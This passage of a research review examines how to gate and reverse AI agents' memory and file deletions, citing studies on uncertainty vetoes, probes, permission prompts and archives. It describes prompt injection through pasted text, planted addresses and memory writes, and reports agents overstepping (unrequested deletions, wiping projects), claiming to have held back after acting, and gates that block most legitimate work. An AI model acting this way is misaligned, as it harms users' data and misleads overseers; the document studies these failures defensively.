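If these rules let a user's request bypass the veto, attackers will shift to making deletions look like user requests.

There is evidence that assistants confuse instructions in pasted text with the user's own. Jarin and colleagues had invented users paste in text containing cues such as "remember", as a copied email might, and then ask for help with another task. With these cues, Copilot stored 65.1% of 83 personal details, up from 39.8% in conversations without them, and Claude stored 47.0%, up from 31.3%. Assistants might also mistake a pasted "forget" for the user's wish, although Jarin and colleagues did not test this.

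Ohrimenko warns that a delete tool the model can call is open to prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in outside content take control of an agent. Ohrimenko suggests checking whether a deletion request came from a trusted source and asking the user to confirm it. The system could list every message it would remove, including derived ones, and explain why. The consultant would then see the email rule on a list that should have contained only an address.

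The software around the model should determine whether a request is genuine, because the model receives only text, and an attacker can write text that sounds like the user. The application can distinguish a request made by a logged-in user's click from one contained in a file that the assistant opened. Lin, Hao and colleagues describe TMA-NM, a system that ties a memory entry's authority to its authenticated origin, so that rewriting the entry later cannot increase its authority. This protection still depends on the software labelling origins correctly.

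A thief who takes over the consultant's account would pass all these checks. Developers can limit the damage by requiring a second confirmation through another channel before the system deletes a stored constraint. They can also let each account delete only the entries it has authority over, so that a thief with the consultant's password could not remove the partner's rule.

Such checks are compatible with the right to erasure. Under Article 12 of the GDPR, a controller with reasonable doubts about a requester's identity may ask for more information to confirm it. Uncertainty can therefore justify pausing an erasure request, but only uncertainty about who is asking, which the requester can resolve by proving their identity. Nobody can resolve the model's uncertainty about whether the address will be useful next year, so a veto based on it could delay the erasure indefinitely.

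## Gates that check before an agent acts

Few studies test a veto on memory deletion, but several test gates on other actions, such as deleting files, moving money and running commands. They measure how much useful work a gate blocks along with the mistakes, and how much of that work a good fallback can recover.

### Acting only if every plausible state is safe

*SafeCommit* (Akewar and Ranjan, 2026) describes a gate for agents that act on what they remember. The gate lists the states the world might be in, given the evidence, and allows an action only if it would be safe in all of them, unlike a veto based on a single score. Otherwise the gate runs a probe. If no probe is worth running, it waits, hands the decision to a person or gives up.

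In their example, a user asks an agent to remove temporary files and send a completion note. According to its memory, a certain folder is disposable and a certain address is the approved recipient, but the agent has no recent confirmation of either. Three states fit the evidence:

- The folder is still temporary and the address is still valid, so both actions are safe.
- The folder now leads to shared results, so deleting it would be unsafe, but sending the note is fine.
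- An attacker planted the address, or a newer one has replaced it, so sending the note would be unsafe.

An agent that considered only the first state would go ahead with the deletion and send the note. The gate blocks both actions and looks for checks that would resolve the uncertainty. It can resolve the deletion by checking who owns the folder and whether its path links somewhere else, and the note by looking up the recipient in a directory. Asking the user "are you sure?" might resolve neither, because the user may not know that the folder has changed.

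The list of states can be short because the gate treats two states as one if the same actions are safe in both. The gate gives priority to probes that should eliminate the most blocking states for the resources they use.

### How the gate limits unsafe actions

The gate scores each candidate state by how poorly it fits the evidence and drops those above a conformal threshold. The threshold is set so that the true state stays on the list with a probability of at least 1 − α, where α is the developer's target, such as 5%. The proof that unsafe actions stay below α is short:

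1. The gate allows an action only if it is safe in every state on the list.
2. If the true state is on the list, the action is therefore safe in reality.
3. An unsafe action can only happen when the true state is missing from the list, and the probability of that is at most α.

This assumes that someone thought of the true state in the first place. Let β be the probability that nobody did. The true state is then missing either because it was never a candidate or because the threshold removed it:

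```
P(unsafe action) ≤ β + (1 − β) × α ≤ α + β
```

With α = 0.05 and β = 0.10, the limit is 14.5%, or 15% by the simpler formula. Better calibration can lower only α. The proof also requires correct rules about which actions are safe in each state, and a high enough probability that the true state is still on the list after any probes. A misleading probe could remove the true state, though accurate probes remove only false ones.

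### What one check recovers

Akewar and Ranjan tested the gate in a simulator where memory could be stale, contradictory, poisoned or out of date about permissions. Each episode had three to six possible states and three possible actions. They set α at 5%, allowed up to two probes, and ran 40,000 test episodes. The fourth column below is calculated from their figures.

| Method | Unsafe actions | Task success | Unsafe share of actions taken | Probes per episode |
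|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the likeliest state | 41.2% | 58.8% | 41% | 0 |
| Abstain if the top states score closely | 19.2% | 48.1% | 29% | 0 |
| Require safety in all states, no probes | 2.5% | 44.7% | 5.3% | 0 |
| Make one random check, then act | 4.8% | 95.2% | 4.8% | 0.64 |
| Require safety in all states, with probes | 2.6% | 97.4% | 2.6% | 0.55 |

Abstaining when scores are close is the most similar of these to an ordinary uncertainty veto. It refused 32.7% of cases, yet more than a quarter of the actions it allowed were unsafe. Misleading evidence can give the wrong state a clearly higher score, so the rule doesn't apply. In the episodes with poisoned memory, the most likely state led to an unsafe action 62.5% of the time.

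Requiring an action to be safe in all states nearly eliminated unsafe actions, but without probes (targeted checks), the gate achieved this by refusing 52.8% of cases. Allowing one probe raised task success from 44.7% to 95.1%, while the rate of unsafe actions barely changed, from 2.5% to 2.6%. Allowing a second probe raised success to 97.4%, and allowing four made no further difference.

The random check also reached 95.2% success, so most of the recovered work came from checking anything at all. Choosing the right check and requiring actions to be safe in all states then cut unsafe actions by almost half. Unsafe actions fell most for contradictory records, from 8.2% to 1.2%, because a random check often examined something unrelated to the contradiction.

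These results come from a simulation with hand-written safety rules, not from deployed agents. The probes always gave correct answers, and there were so few states that even a randomly chosen probe had a good chance of helping. A real agent would have to work out the possible states from messy notes, and some of its probes would be inconclusive.

### Mistakes that don't look uncertain

Akewar and Ranjan also deliberately left the true state off the list. When it was missing 10.1% of the time, unsafe actions rose to 10.1%, and the gate never fell back because the remaining states all led to the same action. A deletion gate could fail in the same way. If it checks only whether the consultant still works for the client, it might let the assistant delete "never email the client without approval", even though the rule also covers a former client.

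Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found a similar weakness in a gate with an ordinary confidence threshold. A language model labels what each of the agent's tools can do, such as delete, send or spend, so that a user's rule like "never delete" covers every tool that can delete. In simulated tests, wrong labels let through 14% of the tools that a rule should have stopped. Asking the user whenever the model's confidence was below 0.6 reduced this to 11%, but raised unnecessary interruptions from 4% to 7%. Only 3 of the 120 tools fell below the threshold, because the model was confident about most of its mistakes.

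This is a direct test of a gate that stops when a model is unsure, although the uncertainty is about what a tool does. The threshold reduced missed dangers by 3 points but increased interruptions by 3 points. That could be worthwhile for permanent deletions, but most of the errors remained.

### Letting an agent quit

A simpler approach is to tell the agent that it may stop. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 12 models on 144 scenarios from ToolEmu, a test environment where a language model simulates the tools. The scenarios involve bank accounts, medical records, smart locks and similar systems, and each request leaves out something important.

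In one example, a user asks the agent to send all their Bitcoin to the address in a note, but the note contains two addresses. With the standard prompt, the agent sends the Bitcoin to the first address. If the prompt mentions the option to quit, the agent notices the ambiguity but still sends the Bitcoin. If the prompt lists when the agent must quit, such as when it needs more information to act safely, the agent stops and asks which address to use.

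On a scale from 0 to 3, the detailed instructions raised safety by 0.40 on average and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. Merely mentioning the option raised safety by only 0.17. The averages combine very different models:

| Model | Safety, before → after | Helpfulness, before → after | Tasks quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 | 58% |
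| GPT-5 | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.78 → 0.81 | 0% |

The six proprietary models gained 0.64 in safety and lost about 0.10 in helpfulness. The open-weight models gained about 0.15 in safety and became slightly more helpful, but most of them rarely quit. The overall drop in helpfulness of 0.03 therefore understates the loss for models that quit often.

The loss of helpfulness would probably also be larger in everyday use. ToolEmu's scenarios are designed to make immediate action risky, so an agent that quits is usually right. Bonagiri and colleagues had no matching set of safe tasks to show how often agents quit unnecessarily. The same instructions could reduce helpfulness much more in a clean-up step that proposes mostly harmless deletions.

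*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 263 pairs of tasks. One task in each pair is fine to carry out, while the other has a single change that makes it wrong to proceed, such as a contradictory instruction or a failed tool. An agent has to get both right, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and the average was 45.7%.

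The agents were no more careful when their actions would change something. They correctly held back on 58.5% of tasks that involved changes such as sending an email or deleting a file, and on 61.8% of tasks that only asked for information. Some failures went beyond poor judgment:

- Seven models cancelled a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.
- When a problem emerged only during the work, 74% of failures came after a tool had already returned the evidence of it.
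- In 115 runs (2.6%), the agent took the action, or delivered the result, and then claimed to have held back.

A probe is therefore of little use if the agent can ignore the answer. For example, the assistant might check the client contract, find that the email rule still applies, and delete the rule anyway. Software outside the model should hold the deletion until the probe returns an answer, and the record of what happened should come from the tool log rather than the agent's account.

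Agents also need to know what to do after stopping. In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) propose checkpoints that choose the agent's next step based on what is missing. The agent asks for clarification if the request is unclear, runs a limited check if it hasn't confirmed a fact, and hands the decision to someone with the authority to make it if it lacks that authority. They tested this on 144 simulated scenarios in personnel and server administration, but only 24 were safe, too few to measure unnecessary blocking well.

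### Deciding whether to use a memory

An agent can also make a mistake by acting on a memory that doesn't fit the situation. Two bugs can produce the same error message but need different fixes, so a coding agent that relies on a similar-looking memory can apply the wrong one. In *Learning When to Remember*, Iscan (2026) built a controller for coding agents that decides whether to use a stored bug fix.

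The controller is a contextual bandit, a learning method that picks an action for each situation and adjusts its choices based on the reward. It can return the best match or a summary of several, ask for feedback, or use no memory. Its inputs include how close the top matches are in score and how often similar memories have misled the agent before.

The rewards make the controller cautious. A fix that proves correct earns 2 points, a wrong one costs 4, and correctly withholding a memory earns 0.5. If p is the probability that the memory is wrong, and only these three rewards count, withholding it is better when

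```
0.5 × p > 2 × (1 − p) − 4 × p,   or   p > 0.31
```

In a replay of 80 recorded decisions, the controller succeeded 62.5% of the time and never passed on a wrong memory. Ordinary retrieval succeeded 50% of the time and passed on a wrong memory in 17.5% of cases. When Iscan removed the options to withhold memory, the controller passed on a wrong memory as often as ordinary retrieval did.

But in a separate test of 56 cases, the controller withheld every memory, including the 24 that would have helped. In this test, 57% of the memories were wrong, well above the 31% cut-off, so a controller that can't tell good memories from bad ones earns more by refusing all of them than by using all of them. As with the invented score C at the start, a threshold can't make up for poor discrimination.

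Iscan's tests are small, use preset labels and involve no live language model. The choice they test is also reversible, since a withheld memory stays in the store and the agent can use it next time. Withholding is cautious when the agent is unsure about a stored bug fix, but dangerous when it is unsure about a stored constraint.

### Asking a person

The most common fallback is to ask the user, but this helps only if the user checks the request. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users of its coding agent accepted 93% of permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. High approval rates alone don't prove that users are careless, because most requests are harmless.

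Anthropic tested whether people pay attention to permission requests by having a research vendor run a coding study with 1,053 paid testers. The vendor replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while an automated classifier blocked the same commands in 937 cases (89%). Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

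Even fresh testers approved about five in six dangerous commands, so fatigue explains only part of the problem, and asking less often would help but not enough. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than the consultant would, and Anthropic published the study to support making the classifier the default.

In an earlier evaluation, Anthropic found that the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history. Similarly, it could treat "tidy up the client notes" as permission to delete the email rule.

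People seem to take deletion more seriously than other requests. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed software practitioners about how they handle permission requests, and 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. For permission requests in general, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 20.6% said they approve by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time.

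Even so, many people approve deletions they never asked for. In another part of the study, Yan had 113 people without a software background supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. At one point, it asked to permanently delete an old work timesheet, which was not part of any task:

| Arrangement | Approved the deletion when asked |
|---|---|
| Approve every action | 12 of 34 (35%) |
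| Approve what an automated reviewer passes on | 16 of 44 (36%) |
| Set general rules first, then approve what they leave open | 17 of 29 (59%) |

The people who set rules could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for all deletions, and 29 of 35 chose "ask". When they were asked later, 59% approved the deletion. The groups are small and the third includes only people who had chosen "ask", so this figure can't be cleanly compared with those for the other groups. It does show that a rule to ask before deleting can still lead to a deletion that nobody requested.

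Approval also fails outside experiments. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 290 public reports of agents misusing files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, actions went through on automatic approval, which some users had turned on to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request included too little information about what the command would do.

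*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of approval designs, found that most requests in commercial products show only a raw command on a single line. If the agent were about to delete the email rule, the consultant might see only a command to delete a file called "client-notes" and could easily approve it without realizing that the file contains the rule.

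It would be better for the agent to ask, "Do you still want to approve emails to this client before I send them?" The consultant can answer this without knowing anything about the memory store, and the answer settles whether the rule still applies. Nobody seems to have tested such questions for memory deletion. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans its agent proposes but only 3% of individual permission requests. This is a hint that such questions might work better, but people may reject a plan because they want something different, not because they have spotted a danger.

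Developers also have to decide which actions an agent must ask about. In simulations with an assumed level of fatigue, *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) found that asking less often helps only if the remaining questions cover the actions that matter. In one of its attack scenarios, an agent wrote something to memory and claimed that the user had asked for it. The attack succeeded under every approval design because the policy allowed memory writes without asking. A deletion could go unchecked in the same way if developers treat changes to memory as internal housekeeping.

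### When the action is deleting a memory

Probes transfer well to memory deletion when a fact about the present determines whether deletion is safe. If the consultant has withdrawn the email rule, the agent can safely delete it whatever the client does next. The agent can therefore use a probe to ask whether the rule still applies, which somebody can answer today, instead of predicting whether it will need the rule.

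This doesn't work for an entry that is still true but may never be useful again, such as the name of the client's previous accountant. No timestamp or contract shows whether someone will ask about it next year, and the consultant may not know either. Akewar and Ranjan's gate would have trouble with such an entry because a future in which somebody needs the name is always plausible. If the gate includes that future in its list, it can never delete the entry. If it leaves that future out and somebody does need the name, the true state was missing from the list and nothing signaled the problem. Requiring safety in every state is therefore better suited to removing entries that are no longer true than entries that are merely unlikely to matter.

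Another difficulty is that the limit of α applies to a single decision, so the risk to a needed entry can build up over repeated reviews. Akewar and Ranjan suggest dividing a total risk allowance among the decisions. A 5% allowance for a year would leave about 0.4% for each monthly review.

Developers of these other gates can also learn from mistakes much sooner. In Zhong and colleagues' study, users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of the reports that record when they noticed, later in 10% and never in 8%. Anthropic's 52 cases of overstepping came from sessions in which an employee refused an action or someone flagged it afterwards. The loss of the email rule could go unnoticed for months, so a developer would have to wait much longer to learn enough outcomes to set a threshold.

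Planted tests can shorten the wait. Just as Anthropic inserted a dangerous command into each session, a developer could add to a copy of a memory store some rules that are certain to matter, leave them unused for a simulated four months, and run the clean-up. The developer could then count how many of the rules the clean-up proposes to delete, how many of those deletions the gate stops, and how many the user approves anyway. Planting some entries that are certainly obsolete would keep a gate that blocks everything from getting a perfect score.

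## Making deletion reversible instead of vetoing it

With an uncertainty veto, the system has to judge an entry correctly before deleting it. If the system can restore deleted entries, someone can correct a wrong deletion later, so the uncertainty score matters less. Researchers have built and tested several reversible designs, but nobody seems to have compared one directly with an uncertainty veto.

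Making deletion reversible could reduce the loss when a deleted memory turns out to matter. In the earlier example, losing the email rule was 50 times as bad as keeping it, so the assistant could delete it only if the chance of needing it was below 2%. Suppose the assistant archives the rule instead, and restores it in time with probability r, at a loss of 1 unit. If the rule turns out to matter, the expected loss is r × 1 + (1 − r) × 50.

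| Chance of restoring the rule in time | Expected loss if needed | Cut-off for removing it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 2% |
| 50% | 25.5 | 4% |
| 90% | 5.9 | 17% |
| 99% | 1.5 | 67% |

An archive helps only if something prompts the assistant to restore the rule before it emails the client. If the rule is restored in time in 90% of cases, scoring a 1% risk as 5%, or the reverse, no longer changes the decision. If it is never restored in time, the archive is no better than permanent deletion.

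### Marking an entry as replaced

The simplest reversible design keeps the old entry and changes its status. *MEMOIR* (2026) describes a system that considers retiring an entry when a newer one is close in meaning and a word-based detector finds signs of a contradiction. The system then uses three prompts to have a language model judge whether the new entry replaces the old one, whether it came later, and whether both could still be true. It retires the old entry if more than 60% of the verdicts, meaning at least two of the three, favor doing so. This threshold resembles one a veto would use, but a wrong decision here changes only the entry's status and doesn't delete its content.

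MemStrata, which Yadav (2026), in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, presents, uses no model for this step. It splits a clearly worded fact into subject, relation and object, such as "the service", "runs on port" and "8000". If a new fact has the same subject and relation but a different object, the software ends the old fact's validity period and links it to its replacement. Searches return only facts that are still valid. Yadav compared this with ordinary retrieval, using a model with 7 billion parameters:

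| Measure | Ordinary retrieval | MemStrata |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on changed facts, four tests | 20–43% | 95–100% |
| Outdated answers when the model had to answer | 15–40% | 0–3% |
| Accuracy on unchanged project facts | 86% | 82% |
| Accuracy on long dialogues | 30% | 30% |

Each test of changed facts had only 20 to 30 scenarios, all built from templates in which one value changed. When Yadav also tried merging near-duplicate entries, which permanently discards detail, accuracy on the two sets of unchanged material fell to 62% and 13%. The experiments show that retired facts stayed out of the answers, but not that the system could restore one when a task needed it.

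MemStrata retires facts when they are contradicted, not when they go unused, so four months without use would not lead it to retire the email rule. But a prohibition doesn't fit neatly into a subject, a relation and one changeable value. Such sentences go to a fallback that relies on similarity and a model's judgment. Yadav found similarity a poor guide, because contradictions were on average slightly more similar to the original fact than rephrasings were.

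### Recording two times for each fact

Some stores record both when a fact was true (valid time) and when the system recorded it (system time). *TOKI* (2026) gives the example of a patient whose record lists penicillin from March, until another writer enters amoxicillin on April 15.

Suppose the consultant lifts the email rule on March 1 but tells the assistant on March 10. If the store records both dates, a developer can see that the rule no longer applied on March 5 and that the assistant had not yet been told. If the March 10 entry was a mistake, the developer can recover the earlier state. In *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* (2026), a delete command ends both the period when the fact was true (its valid time) and the period when the store treated it as current, but physically removes nothing. The simpler store in *LEDGER* (2026) starts a fact's valid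 time when someone states the fact, so it would date the change to March 10.

A full history can still confuse the model that reads it. *Ground Truth First* (Spencer, 2026) compared ways of presenting updated facts. A model answered 79 of 81 questions correctly when the history appeared as ordinary prose, but 72 when it appeared as separate dated versions, because the outdated values reappeared. Zep, a commercial memory system, also uses a graph with two timestamps per fact. Spencer cites a 2025 benchmark on which Zep correctly answered only 7% of single-fact questions about updated facts, and Mem0 18%. Both products may have changed since.

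### Keeping everything and choosing later

An append-only store goes further and never edits or removes a record. *APEX-MEM*, by Banerjee, Moshtaghi and colleagues, describes a system that stores every version of each record and has a retrieval agent resolve conflicts when a question arrives.

Mem0 has moved to this approach, and an outside review of its open-source code from May 2026 found the same add-only extraction. Mem0 also ranks memories lower when nobody has accessed them for a while, but states that nothing is "deleted or hidden". Anthropic's memory tool, by contrast, still gives the model an ordinary delete command.

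There is good evidence for postponing the choice of what to keep. When Li and Li hid the question from the model that selected facts from the archive, accuracy fell by 12 to 18 points on three sets of questions. A clean-up step always has to choose without seeing the question. When they stopped the system from restoring retired entries, accuracy fell by 3 to 9 points.

Spencer found that the advantage of keeping everything grows with time. The test followed six fictional users and asked about early events after three and nine weeks. At week three, a memory that evicts entries to stay within a fixed size limit scored 96%, higher than a graph without a limit. By week nine, the size-limited memory had fallen to 72%, while the graph had reached 90%. The two systems differ in other ways, but Spencer attributes the decline to the eviction of early content.

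### Why a delay and a notice help

A system can also wait before it deletes. The clearest evidence on delay comes from an October 2026 study of coding agents. Vallecillos-Ruiz, Bouzenia and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting*, randomly deleted parts of two agents' working text while they fixed 100 real software issues. They deleted the model's reasoning, the output of its tools or both, either at once or two turns later. The table shows the number of issues solved:

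| Deleted text | Mini-SWE-agent, delayed | Mini-SWE-agent, immediate | Trae agent, delayed | Trae agent, immediate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of tokens, reasoning and tool output | 69 | 31 | 71 | 58 |
| 50% of tokens, tool output only | 69 | 65 | 70 | 29 |
| Tool output of about half of all turns | 73 | 72 | 72 | 73 |
| Reasoning and tool output of every turn | 59 | 2 | 43 | 0 |

Without deletion, the agents solved about 73 and 75 issues. Delayed deletion significantly reduced the number solved in 5 of 42 comparisons, and immediate deletion did so in 19.

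"Immediate" here means before the agent had read the text, so the delay ensured that the agent read each result at least once. That matters less for the email rule, which the assistant has already read many times. The deletions were also reversible in practice, because the agents could open the same files again. They re-read deleted output 1.5 to 5 times as often as output they still had. But if the consultant typed the rule into a chat months ago, the assistant may have nothing to re-read.

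The study is less informative about deletion notices. Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues tested no version without a notice, so its separate effect is unknown. They replaced the content of a removed turn with a one-line notice, and when they removed scattered tokens, they left a notice along with the remaining fragments. The fragments did seem to cause trouble. With half of the tool output deleted immediately, Trae agent got stuck repeating one command in 67 of 100 runs when fragments remained, and in 8 when whole turns were missing. The researchers suggest that the agent sometimes mistook the fragments for damaged files and tried to repair them. For a stored constraint, fragments could be worse than nothing, because the consultant's rule without its first word reads "email the client without approval".

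*Agent-Controlled Forgetting for Tool-Using Agents* (Franke, 2026) tested notices together with an archive. A coding agent could replace any tool result with a short note and recover the exact original later. In the main test, it archived 26 results, replacing 2.2 million characters with fewer than 10,000. It finished with a prompt a quarter of the usual size and passed the same two tests as an agent that kept everything. The agent never recovered anything, so the experiment shows that the archive stored the results correctly but doesn't show whether the agent would have known when to use it. In an earlier task, the agent scored 4 out of 12 with the archive and 6 without it.

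Delays and notices can each provide some of a veto's protection. A delay postpones permanent deletion while new evidence may still arrive, which the option-value argument supports. It doesn't require a score to identify doubtful entries, and it can't block a deletion forever because it ends. A notice such as "archived: a restriction on emailing this client" makes the assistant more likely to restore the rule in time.

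Delayed purges and notices are both harder to apply to rarely used rules. Suppose tasks that need the email rule arrive at random, six months apart on average. The next such task would fall within a 30-day delay only about 15% of the time, and within a one-year delay about 86% of the time. There seems to be no published test of a delayed purge from long-term agent memory. Notices save little space when the deleted entry is short. Franke's notices averaged about 370 characters, while the email rule has about 40, so it would be simpler to leave the rule in place.

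### Staging and undoing file changes

Agents often keep their memory in ordinary files, so the file system can make deletions reversible. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a layer between a coding agent and the disk. If the assistant deleted the file containing the email rule, YoloFS would handle it like this:

1. It marks the file as absent in the assistant's view but leaves the real file untouched.
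2. After the command, it saves a snapshot and lists the changed files. The assistant can return to an earlier snapshot if something looks wrong.
3. At the end of the session, the consultant reviews the remaining changes and commits or discards them. The assistant can't commit them itself.

Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which a routine command secretly destroyed files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user in one. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and in the other three the changes stayed staged for the user. The test projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, which made unexpected changes easy to spot.

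In the three misses, the damage looked like part of the job. In one, a deployment script deleted the source folder and the agent considered this normal. Deleting a note that nobody has used for four months also looks like normal tidying, so the assistant would probably not reverse it. The consultant might miss it too, and committing the changes makes the deletion permanent long before the next client email. Staging is therefore better at catching accidents, such as a command that wipes the whole memory folder, than misjudgments about what will matter later.

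The agent must also be unable to damage the backup. Zhong and colleagues point out that Git, a common tool for tracking versions of code, keeps its history in an ordinary folder that an agent can delete. An undo log can also miss changes. The coding agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) logs file operations so that the user can reverse them, but only those made with its own file tools. The system takes separate snapshots for more complete recovery. Of the incidents with a known outcome that Zhong and colleagues collected, 40% involved at least some permanent loss.

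### Protections the agent cannot change

A fixed protection needs no estimate of future use. In YoloFS, the consultant could make the folder with the email rule read-only, and the assistant could not change that setting. Franke's archive likewise excludes the user's messages, and *LEDGER* ranks sources by trust to decide which of two conflicting values takes precedence. Goel and colleagues argue that the memory system should handle such duties, not the agent working on a task. The stored information outlives any one agent, several agents may share it, and an agent trying to finish its task is badly placed to govern the information it is using.

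The protection has to apply to the file itself, because an agent that cannot delete a note with its file tool may still be able to delete it from the command line. In 77 of the 290 incident reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, restrictions covered the agent's built-in tools but not its shell commands.

Write protection also preserves only the text of a rule. The reports include 38 in which an agent ignored an instruction and 28 in which the instruction had dropped out of its working text. For the email rule, it would be safer to have the mail software hold every message to the client until someone approves it, which would work even if the assistant had forgotten the rule. This is possible only for rules that software can check, unlike "be tactful with this client".

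Fixed rules can become outdated. If the consultant withdraws the email rule but forgets to change the setting in the mail software, every message will still wait for approval. People may respond to such obstacles by switching protection off. In one report, a user disabled delete protection so that an agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Giving each protected rule a named owner and a review date would make this less likely.

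### Safeguards that an agent can forget

Liu (2026) argues in *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* that agents will inevitably fail without warning unless deterministic constraints outside the model keep them in check. The argument applies to memory because an agent can lose a safeguard that exists only in its notes. Clean-up or compaction can remove a line such as "don't delete notes you are unsure about", and the agent may not notice that anything is missing.

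The evidence on compaction supports this. In Chen's tests, the violations that followed summarization disappeared once software re-inserted the rules. The argument rules out relying on a prompt that asks the model to veto its own deletions, but it still allows an uncertainty veto, because application code can enforce the veto even if the score comes from a model.

Liu's stronger claim is that disorder grows exponentially with the number of interactions, S(t) = S₀ × e^(αt). Liu's own figures for data passed along a chain of steps don't fit this well. The last two columns are calculated from them:

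| Steps in the chain | Data still consistent | Share of remaining consistency lost per added step | Points lost per added step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | – | – |
| 2 | 87.4% | 13% | 12.6 |
| 3 | 74.1% | 15% | 13.3 |
| 5 | 51.8% | 16% | 11.2 |
| 10 | 23.5% | 15% | 5.7 |

Each step loses roughly the same share of what remains, as happens when independent errors accumulate. If disorder means lost consistency, its growth slows as the chain gets longer, whereas under the formula it accelerates. The chain also starts with zero disorder, which the formula doesn't allow.

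Liu reports that adherence to rules kept across sessions fell from 94% in the first ten sessions to 61% in sessions 180 to 200. Many curves fit these two points, so they don't establish that violations grow exponentially. If violations had grown exponentially from 6% to 39% and continued to do so, they would exceed 100% by about session 280. The case for enforcing safeguards in software is sound without assuming exponential growth, because it requires only that an agent can lose a rule.

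### Archived rules that nobody looks up

The main weakness of reversible deletion is that an agent has no obvious reason to search for a rule it has lost. If the assistant never looks in the archive, the email rule stored there doesn't constrain it. Mem0's ranking could have a similar effect without archiving anything, because a prohibition that has been idle for months ranks lower in the search results.

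Including the archive in every search would help the assistant find the rule but would also bring back the clutter. Mem0's overall score on BEAM fell from 64.1 with histories of one million tokens to 48.6 with ten million. Its score for following instructions barely changed, from 85.2 to 82.5, but its score for reasoning about time fell from 61.8 to 16.3. Mem0 attributes the lower scores partly to similar entries competing in the search. The comparison doesn't show whether deletion would have helped.

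A compromise is to search the archive for restrictions only before actions with lasting effects. Before sending an email, for example, the software could look up every archived rule that mentions the recipient. Nobody seems to have tested this for agent memory. Archiving a memory also doesn't satisfy a valid request to erase it.

### Where an uncertainty score still helps

A reversible design can use the score to decide which deletions a person should review first. The score only has to rank deletions well for this. Scores A and B, the invented examples introduced earlier, would both work without adjustment because they ranked deletions perfectly, even though they were badly calibrated.

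Even a mediocre ranking of archived entries helps the consultant find those that still matter. Suppose that 5 of 100 entries still matter and the consultant has time to review 20. A random 20 would include one of the five on average. The 20 ranked highest by a score with an AUROC of 0.66, about as good as the better estimate in the eviction study described earlier, would include about two, assuming that the scores of entries that matter and entries that don't follow bell curves of equal width. If a score this weak were used to veto deletions, the developer would have to choose between many wrong deletions and many wrong retentions.

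The score could also set how long the system waits before a purge. The system might keep an old lunch preference for a month and a doubtful note about a client for two years. A minimum delay for every entry would also give some protection against confident mistakes. When the delay ends for a stored constraint, the system should ask the person who set the rule before purging it.
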